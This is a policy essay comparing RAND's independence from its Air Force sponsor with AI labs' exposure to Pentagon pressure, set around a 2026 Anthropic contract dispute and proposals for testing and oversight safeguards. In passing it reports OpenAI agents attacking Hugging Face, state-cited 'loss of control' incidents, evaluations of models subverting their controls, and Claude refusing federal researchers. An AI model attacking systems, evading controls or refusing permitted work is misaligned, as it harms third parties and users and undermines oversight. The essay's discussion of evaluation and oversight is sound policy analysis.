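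The main argument didn't depend on which side had the better fighter. Defense Industry Daily's *The F-35's Air-to-Air Capability Controversy* explains that the researchers assumed, for the sake of argument, that Chinese missiles could not hit the F-22s. Even then, if fewer than half their shots succeeded, the F-22s ran out of missiles while Chinese fighters remained. Those fighters could then shoot down the refueling tankers, and the F-22s would run out of fuel and crash.

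In September 2008, Australian newspapers reported that Russian-built fighters had beaten F-35s in a simulated battle. Australia was considering buying the F-35, and its defense minister asked for a full report. On September 19, Lockheed Martin's *Setting the Record Straight on F-35* (2008) quoted the general in charge of the F-35 program calling the newspaper reports "completely false and misleading."

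RAND issued its own denial six days later. In *Statement Regarding Media Coverage of F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2008), the director of Project AIR FORCE said that at the war game, RAND had presented no analysis of the F-35's performance. He added that neither the game nor RAND's supporting assessments had compared "the fighting qualities of particular fighter aircraft."

A leaked copy of the briefing makes the denial look incomplete. Two of the backup slides, which presenters usually keep for questions, compare the F-35 with other fighters. One describes the F-35 as "double inferior" to modern Russian and Chinese designs at close range, with the line "Can't turn, can't climb, can't run." The comparison was rough because it relied on published figures for engine thrust and wing area, but it was clearly between particular aircraft.

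The statement could still be literally true if nobody showed those slides at the game and they were not part of RAND's support for it. Defense Industry Daily, which had obtained the briefing, accepted the denial on this point but thought the briefing had clear implications for the F-35. RAND could have said both that its researchers had doubts about the aircraft in close combat and that the newspapers were wrong about the war game. It said only that the newspapers were wrong, which was more convenient for the Air Force.

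That is reasonable evidence that RAND was cautious in its public relations, but not that the Air Force changed the research, since the slides were blunt. By 2015, Stillion had left RAND and was publishing on air combat for another think tank. His biography in Stillion (2015) gives no reason for the move, so it would be unfair to treat it as a punishment.

It is also hard to say whether the briefing was unwelcome to the Air Force. It embarrassed the F-35 program, but anyone in the service who wanted more F-22s could have used its argument about numbers. The same argument could favor buying many F-35s, except that an F-35 in its stealthiest configuration carried at most half as many missiles as an F-22. Anyone counting how many studies pleased or displeased their sponsors would have to decide which Air Force office's opinion to record.

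### A servant of the Air Force?

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, a RAND consultant for a few years from 1967, thought RAND was too close to the government. In a review essay published on ZNetwork, he predicted that historians would come to see it as "a handmaiden of the government" that was very cautious about telling officials the truth. He blamed its analysts for encouraging military rule in Asia, exaggerating the Soviet threat in the 1980s and overlooking the violence of American-backed dictatorships in Latin America.

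Johnson credited RAND with an unmatched record of "unbiased, unblinking analyses" of technical and carefully limited problems, but he objected to its advice on large questions of war and peace. This distinction is plausible, since an analyst's loyalties have more influence where the evidence is thin. However, on those large questions it is also hardest to show that RAND was biased rather than mistaken, or that Johnson's own politics did not affect his choice of examples.

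RAND's defenders can point to its refusal to support the B-70, its warning about bomber bases and its criticism of the planning for Iraq, all of which upset powerful people. These cases show that RAND could disagree with its sponsors, but not that it usually did so when it should have.

Both defenders and critics of RAND's independence can cite the career of Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study of bomber bases. Defenders can point to the Air Force's acceptance of most of his team's recommendations by October 1953, after about 92 briefings in Washington. Critics can point to 1963, when RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, fired him. Johnson's essay attributes the firing to Wohlstetter's disagreements with the Air Force, but also to his support for John F. Kennedy and a feud with a colleague.

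Critics and defenders also choose their examples from a very large number of studies. Blair told investigators that he signed the orders for about 300 IDA studies a year, or about 3,000 in a decade. If a critic found ten examples of bias in that decade and a defender found ten examples of courage, they would have covered less than 1 percent of the work, and they would have picked those cases because they were dramatic. The other roughly 2,980 studies could lean heavily toward the sponsors or hardly at all.

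A random sample would be more useful than either list. An auditor with the right clearances could randomly select 100 of IDA's 300 studies from one year. Outsiders would record what each sponsor had wanted before they read the results. The auditor could then compare the drafts with the final reports and interview the analysts. If 10 of the 100 had changed under pressure, the share for the whole year would probably be between 5 and 17 percent. The auditor would also need a list of proposals sponsors had turned down to learn about the studies that never began.

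## How an AI lab's dependence on national security customers differs

The companies that build the leading AI models get little of their money from the military, but they can still come under the kind of pressure RAND felt in 1961. In 2026, Anthropic faced the loss of billions of dollars after a dispute over a Pentagon contract worth far less.

A lab's judgment here means its decisions about what to report on its models' safety, which uses to forbid, and when and to whom to release a model. RAND exercised its judgment in studies that the Air Force could ignore, whereas a lab can refuse to supply its model.

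### What the labs sell to the military

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that month, and OpenAI had received one in June. The government may spend less than the ceiling. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the maximum, according to its award notice.

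American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also has a Top Secret facility clearance, which the government granted after vetting the company for 18 months. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model, and said it would add xAI's Grok. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified networks.

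Some of the ties are personal. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. One was Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and another was Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer. The other two came from Palantir and Meta. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board the year before. These ties give officers easy access to people who make product decisions and may make an executive more sympathetic to what the Army wants, but they are weak evidence that the Army has changed any of those decisions.

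### How small the contracts are

OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion, and Anthropic said its rate had passed $5 billion that August. The table compares the contract ceilings with those figures and with the income of a center that had one dominant sponsor. It spreads Anthropic's ceiling over two years and OpenAI's over one, because the Pentagon expected OpenAI's work to take about a year.

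| Organization | Defense money in a year | Total income in a year | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace center, fiscal year 1994 | $363 million received | $379 million | 96% |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | up to $200 million | about $10 billion | up to 2% |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 | up to $100 million | about $5 billion | up to 2% |

Even these shares are probably too high, because they assume the Pentagon spends the full amount. Both companies have also grown a great deal since then. For Google, whose parent company took in about $350 billion in 2024, the whole award would be less than 0.1% of one year's revenue.

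xAI was a possible exception. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that it expected only about $500 million in revenue that year, so a $200 million award spread over two years could have supplied a fifth of it. SpaceX, which launches military satellites, has since bought xAI. The combined company's dependence on the Pentagon now has more to do with rockets than with Grok.

The table leaves out sales to defense contractors that build Claude into their own products. Those sales turned out to matter much more to Anthropic than the Pentagon's award.

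### What each side wanted

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

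In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar language in all its contracts for buying AI.

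Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, gave two examples of what worried him. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had suggested officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude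 Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, made a more general version of the argument about uncertainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a company may decline the military's business, but that a supplier of critical AI should not reserve control over its lawful uses.

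Anthropic probably knows more than a general does about whether Claude can safely control a weapon, which is a technical question. But knowing how to train a model gives a company no special authority on political questions, such as whether surveillance law is too weak. A company may still refuse to sell because it thinks a use is unsafe or the law is too weak, much as RAND refused to judge manufacturers' proposals. The Pentagon's objection to a refusal is strongest after it has built a model into its operations, because refusing then could endanger people who had relied on the model.

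### From a deadline to a blacklist

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

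Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have covered Amazon and Google. Both sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and each owns at least 10 percent of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

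The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began dropping Claude within days. A Food and Drug Administration contractor switched to a competitor's model. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

Hegseth's formal decision, dated March 3, was narrower than his announcement. It excluded Anthropic from defense purchases under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

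OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its own deal for classified networks, announced on February 28, but it also stated three limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists the prohibited uses as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. CDO Magazine (2026) reported that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that on March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on the surveillance of Americans that also covers personal data bought from companies.

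The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI some limits on the same subjects it had fought over with Anthropic. The two cases may differ in who decides what the limits allow. The government gave up nothing if OpenAI's limits only repeat existing legal prohibitions, but if they go further, it is hard to see why similar limits made Anthropic a threat. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic did not deserve that label.

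### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over one of the laws. It sued over the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had assigned challenges under that law to that court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. In his memorandum supporting the government's decision, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The record contained no concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

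She also found little support for the supposed danger. Michael had first said that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before use, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such tampering. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other company's model, and relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

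In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary," while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that a supplier's good intentions do not matter under the 2018 act, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would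 train restrictions into the next version of Claude.

As evidence, the majority cited Anthropic's objection to a possible operation and Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a federal agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The second example is weak because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

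The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court thought it was the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The evidence of retaliation seems stronger for the sweeping announcements of February 27, which attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, than for a decision simply to stop buying Claude. Neither court thought the Pentagon had to keep buying it.

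Under the appeals court's reasoning, a lab has a constitutional right to argue that its model is unsafe for some military use, but if it acts on that judgment by refusing to permit the use, the Pentagon can exclude it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or be designated a threat.

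Her warning could apply to OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs its own safety system for the Pentagon, including classifiers (programs that check how people use a model) that it can update. Anthropic had no such control over Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. OpenAI may therefore have more technical power to block a request than Anthropic, which the government excluded for fear that it might block one. OpenAI's agreement may oblige it to allow every lawful request, but Anthropic's contract would have bound it too, and the government argued that a contract was not enough protection.

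In late November 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, while Judge Lin's injunction still blocked the other measures. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

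Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Where the dependence lies

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it half to all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients. It put the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most Anthropic could have earned in a year from its own Pentagon award. A company suing over its losses has reason to overestimate them, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

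In 1961 the Air Force could hurt RAND by spending less of its own money, whereas the Pentagon hurt Anthropic by telling other companies what they could buy. A lab with thousands of business customers is less diversified than it looks, because many of them also work for the government and one order can affect them all.

The exclusion now in force is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Even so, some contractors may drop Claude to avoid working out which projects the order covers.

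A security clearance matters less to an AI lab than to RAND, which needed classified information to write its studies. Anthropic can train and test Claude without such information. Without a clearance, it would lose access to the market for classified systems and any feedback officials chose to give it about how Claude performed on them.

Labs also need more from the government than contracts. They need permits and power for data centers, and export licenses to use advanced American chips in some foreign countries. OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi, for example, needs such licenses. Congress and the agencies can also regulate how labs test and release their models. The use of any of these powers could hurt a lab more than losing a defense contract, so a lab might agree to relax a restriction to stay on good terms with the officials who hold them.

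Officials could use permits and exports to pressure a lab, but the Anthropic dispute doesn't show that they have. Trump mentioned neither in his post about the company, though he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic failed to help during the phase-out.

### How a lab differs from a center

An AI lab sells the product it would be advising the government on, whereas a federally funded research and development center has no product to recommend to its sponsor. For the same reason, a company that helps write a test for AI models should not then compete to pass it. This conflict of interest makes a lab's statements more believable when they go against its commercial interest. When Anthropic said that Claude was not ready to run weapons, it was arguing against a sale. When OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, it was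 defending a sale and criticizing a competitor. Amodei was also criticizing a competitor when he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

Unlike RAND and Aerospace, AI labs also have investors. Investors may press a lab to accept terms that its safety staff dislike, particularly if refusing would put billions of dollars at risk. But their money, along with commercial sales, also lets a lab survive a refusal, and Aerospace had no comparable protection.

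Competition makes it easier for the government to replace a lab that refuses. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI made its agreement within days. The Army had the same advantage when it broke with Ellis Johnson in 1961. If a lab refuses, the military may therefore do the same things with another supplier, though that supplier might adopt some of the same limits, as OpenAI did.

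Unlike RAND, an AI lab restricts what its customer may do, and this difference caused the 2026 dispute. When RAND declined to support the B-70, the Air Force could still ask for the bomber. Anthropic wanted its view of autonomous weapons to bind the Pentagon for as long as the Pentagon used Claude. That gives officials a better reason to object than the Air Force had, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them. It also makes the lab's judgment a more useful check, since officials can't simply ignore it.

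A lab has more freedom than RAND had to argue its case in public. Much of the evidence behind RAND analysts' criticism of the Vietnam War was classified, but Anthropic based its argument largely on its own knowledge of Claude. Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay and a newspaper interview during the negotiations. Michael, however, cited this publicity as a reason to distrust the company.

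Other companies have presumably noticed what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work at major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. These are predictions, some from people with an interest in the case. Outsiders might never find out if a lab quietly dropped a restriction before negotiations began.

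Anthropic kept two of its restrictions when that threatened to be very expensive, but it had already agreed to give up most of the others. Some of those may have made little sense for a military customer. People outside the negotiations can't easily tell which ones Anthropic dropped because it had changed its mind and which it dropped to keep the Pentagon's business.

The government also depends on the labs. On April 7, about a month after the exclusion, Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials before releasing the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. By mid-April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Franklin Collbohm had relied on the Air Force's similar need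 for RAND when he defied the service in 1962. Officials wanted Mythos enough to keep talking to Anthropic, but the Pentagon did not withdraw the exclusion.

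## Which safeguards could work for an AI lab

A lab cannot make the Pentagon keep buying its model, and neither court in the Anthropic dispute thought the Pentagon had to. Safeguards can still help a lab find its model's faults, report them to the customer and refuse to vouch for a bad use without ruining itself. This is hard because the company wants the sale and the customer may want a particular answer. Most of what an AI lab could copy from the federal centers works better against the company's desire for the sale than against pressure from the customer.

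### A separate unit for testing and advice

A lab could set up a nonprofit, or a unit with its own board and budget, to test models for government customers and advise on their use. The rest of the company would keep selling models. The main purpose would be to keep the company's interest in sales from affecting the test results.

A lab could in principle adopt the full FFRDC model without ending its commercial business, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation's ban on competing for federal contracts need not cover a center's parent company. OpenAI, for example, could operate a center and keep selling ChatGPT to everyone else, including the Navy.

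The conflict of interest is harder to solve because the unit would be judging its owner's model. A firewall between the unit and the sales staff would not help because the testers would still know who owned them, which is the reason GAO gave in *Aetna*.

A unit owned by a lab therefore should not compare the lab's model with a rival's, or write the test the government uses to decide which model to buy. It could still look for faults in its owner's models and report them to the government, though officials might wonder whether it had left any out. An independent nonprofit could also compare rival models, but it would need a contractual right to see them before release.

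A ban on selling models would keep the unit from developing its own products the way Ramo-Wooldridge did. Contracting officers can already write such a ban into a contract. It would also have to cover owning shares, because many AI researchers own stock in their employers, which gives a tester a financial stake in the result.

Replacing those shares with cash would be expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The federation, a think tank, expects freedom to publish to attract some of them anyway, since top researchers have been seeking university jobs that pay much less. Recruiting a few dozen people this way is plausible, but recruiting several hundred is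 less so.

Separating the testers also doesn't shield the people who run the company from pressure. Dario Amodei had to answer Hegseth's deadline himself, and a chief executive would still decide which uses to forbid and whether to sign. The lab could even use an honest testing unit as cover by praising its independence while ignoring its reports. So the reports need to reach someone who can overrule the chief executive.

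### A board or trust with a vote on defense contracts

A company's charter could bar large military or intelligence contracts unless a committee of directors or trustees who own no shares approves them. The testing unit would report directly to this committee. This would require no new law, though the company's investors would probably have to agree.

The committee would restrain executives who want the revenue. It would also help those who want to resist the customer, because a chief executive who cannot sign alone has less reason to give in during a tense meeting.

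The committee should vote before the company signs a contract and again before each renewal, but should not be able to suspend the contract in between. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic over a fear of future restrictions, and a trust that could switch off a model during a military operation would make that fear reasonable. A refusal before signing does not endanger anyone who already relies on the model.

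Committee members would need security clearances to learn what some contracts were for. The government, which is also the customer, grants those clearances and can withdraw them, so it would have some control over who sits on the committee.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have bodies that could do part of this job. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was one of the first trustees, but he left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

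Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust checks the company, mainly by limiting investors' control of the board, but it does not check the customer. The trustees can choose directors who would turn down a bad contract, but Anthropic has not announced any right for the trustees to vote on contracts. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

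The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more direct powers. It appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it reorganized in October 2025. But at the time, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

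The foundation also oversees only the company. Its committee could probably stop a model too dangerous for anyone to use, but it is less clear whether it could object to one customer's use of a model already on sale. Paul Nakasone, the former National Security Agency chief on OpenAI's board, joined the committee in 2024 and presumably understands better than most directors what an intelligence agency might do with a model.

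### Limiting dependence on one customer

A lab could cap the share of its revenue that comes from any one customer. It could adopt this rule on its own, and the customer's threats would be less frightening. But a simple cap would not have helped Anthropic, whose Pentagon award was a tiny part of its income.

Suppose a lab takes in $20 billion a year, including $200 million from the Pentagon and $3 billion from defense contractors. The Pentagon supplies 1 percent of the lab's revenue, well under a 5 percent cap. Then the Pentagon cancels its contract and tells contractors to drop the lab, which loses 40 percent of its business with them. The lab's total loss is $1.4 billion, or 7 percent of its revenue.

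A useful cap would count all the income that one official could cut off. That would be hard to calculate, since the lab would need to know which of its thousands of customers have defense contracts and whether they use its model on those contracts. Investors would also object to turning away good business to guard against a quarrel that might never happen. A cash reserve, like the one Frank Stanton wanted for RAND, might protect the lab almost as well at lower cost.

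A limit on how many staff work only for one agency makes more sense inside the testing unit. If 40 of its 50 testers work only on one agency's classified projects, their jobs depend on that agency, even if it provides little of the company's revenue. The unit could limit such staff to half its testers and rotate people through other work, but they would then know each customer less well.

### Money that survives an unwelcome finding

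A rule against cutting the unit's budget over one finding would be hard to enforce, because managers can always give another reason. Paying five years of the unit's budget into a separate account at the start would be safer. The company could decide on funding for the next five years in the third year, so that the testers were never close to running out of money. This arrangement would protect them from their own executives as well as from the customer.

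A government customer cannot easily make the same commitment. Federal agencies can normally end a contract whenever it suits them, and they generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated. Some multi-year contracts require the government to pay a charge if it cancels early. This charge could cover the unit's costs while it looked for other work, but Congress would have to do more to guarantee the unit's income.

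Part of the research budget should pay for work that neither the executives nor the customer requested. The Center for Naval Analyses once had 23 percent of its budget available for such work. An AI lab would have to reserve computing power too, because safety researchers can do little without it.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new safety team, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its share. An outside auditor with access to the usage records could have determined whether that was true. The auditor would also have to check how the researchers used the computing power, since a company can relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.

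### A deadline for security review

The contract could give government reviewers 60 days to mark the secret passages in a test report, after which the unit could publish the rest. If the reviewers missed the deadline or blocked the whole report, an official outside the office that bought the model would decide. This would help prevent the customer from suppressing findings, which most of the other safeguards do not do.

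The main change would be to the contract. A standard defense clause has long required contractors to get written approval before releasing even unclassified information about their work. Contractors must ask a set time in advance, but the clause sets no deadline for the government to answer. The Army held up the release of RAND's unclassified study of planning for postwar Iraq for about three years.

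Secret material cannot be published even when a deadline requires it, and a model's weakness may itself be a secret. If a model often misses messages in a particular dialect, an enemy who learned this could switch to that dialect. In such cases the full report could go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, while the public learned only that the model had failed a test. Officials could abuse this exception, but at least some people outside the agency would know what the report found.

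### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Until then, outsiders had usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and wanted this kind of work, but its point about timing is sound.

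The evaluators are in roughly the position RAND was in with the Air Force. The lab chooses them, controls their access to its secrets and decides whether to invite them back. So the main question is whether they are independent of it.

As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals.

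Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms and adds that newer evaluators get less access and need approval to publish.

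On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though it may suggest names.

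Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Its terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, include some good protections:

- It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.
- It will say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.
- Its full report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes.

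But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the four evaluators good choices but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part, whose primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, looked like contract work for OpenAI.

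OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI will decide how much access to grant just after it reads the first report. Even an unpaid evaluator can lose the next invitation if the lab dislikes its findings.

Payment is a more obvious problem at Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly to evaluate it. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as something evaluators need, including not owning shares in the lab they examine.

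Embedded evaluators check the company, and METR's terms are good enough to make that check meaningful, but they don't check the customer. Anthropic does not let even METR see customer data, and Anthropic itself could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Evaluators might show that a model is unreliable in general without learning that an intelligence agency is using it to choose targets.

### The White House accord and state laws

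President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on September 29, 2026. Under it, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign an independent board committee to receive their reports and make sure problems are fixed. The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws."

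*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so it checks a company only as far as the company cooperates. It has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor and a method that suit it. The promises concern the companies' own controls and don't limit what the government may demand as a customer.

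A company could still get most of the board safeguard without creating another body if it gave its existing board committee a vote on defense contracts as well.

State laws are compulsory, but so far they mostly require transparency. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It does not make them hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

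These laws act as a check on the company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state attorney general does not answer to the Pentagon, which is an advantage when the Pentagon is the customer. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law may not help an employee who is worried about a lawful military use.

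In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a federal agency that could block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft, according to The Decoder. This would be a far stronger check on the company, but it would also give the federal government, which is already a customer, another way to punish a lab. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the agency outside the Pentagon, writing the standards into law and letting companies appeal to a court.

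### Proposals for a public evaluator

A government-sponsored center could test models without having its own to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a National AI Laboratory would create a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop ways to measure models, look for security risks, help write international standards and advise on export controls.

Under the plan, a prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation of American Scientists compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year. Either version would mostly test existing models, because training a leading model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the work,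 which would satisfy the rule that an agency must have enough expertise to judge the research center it sponsors.

Setting up the laboratory would take perhaps 12 to 18 months from the first public notice. The Commerce Department's cybersecurity center, which MITRE runs, took about 17 months. AI models will change a great deal in that time, but so will any alternative the government builds.

A center sponsored by the Commerce Department would be independent of both AI companies and the Pentagon. But the department also wants to sell American AI abroad, and the plan lists export promotion among the laboratory's purposes. A report that a leading American model was unsafe would be awkward for the department. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The plan also lets the department set the laboratory's priorities through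 its contracts and reserves no money for questions the staff choose.

Using existing centers would be quicker. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the Defense Department to designate centers such as those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses as outside assessors of AI evaluation standards. MITRE (2025), which would presumably get some of the work, also urged the White House to use existing laboratories and FFRDCs for AI research. These centers have cleared staff and no models to sell, so they would check the company well. They would hardly check the Defense Department, which would be their sponsor and wants to use the models.

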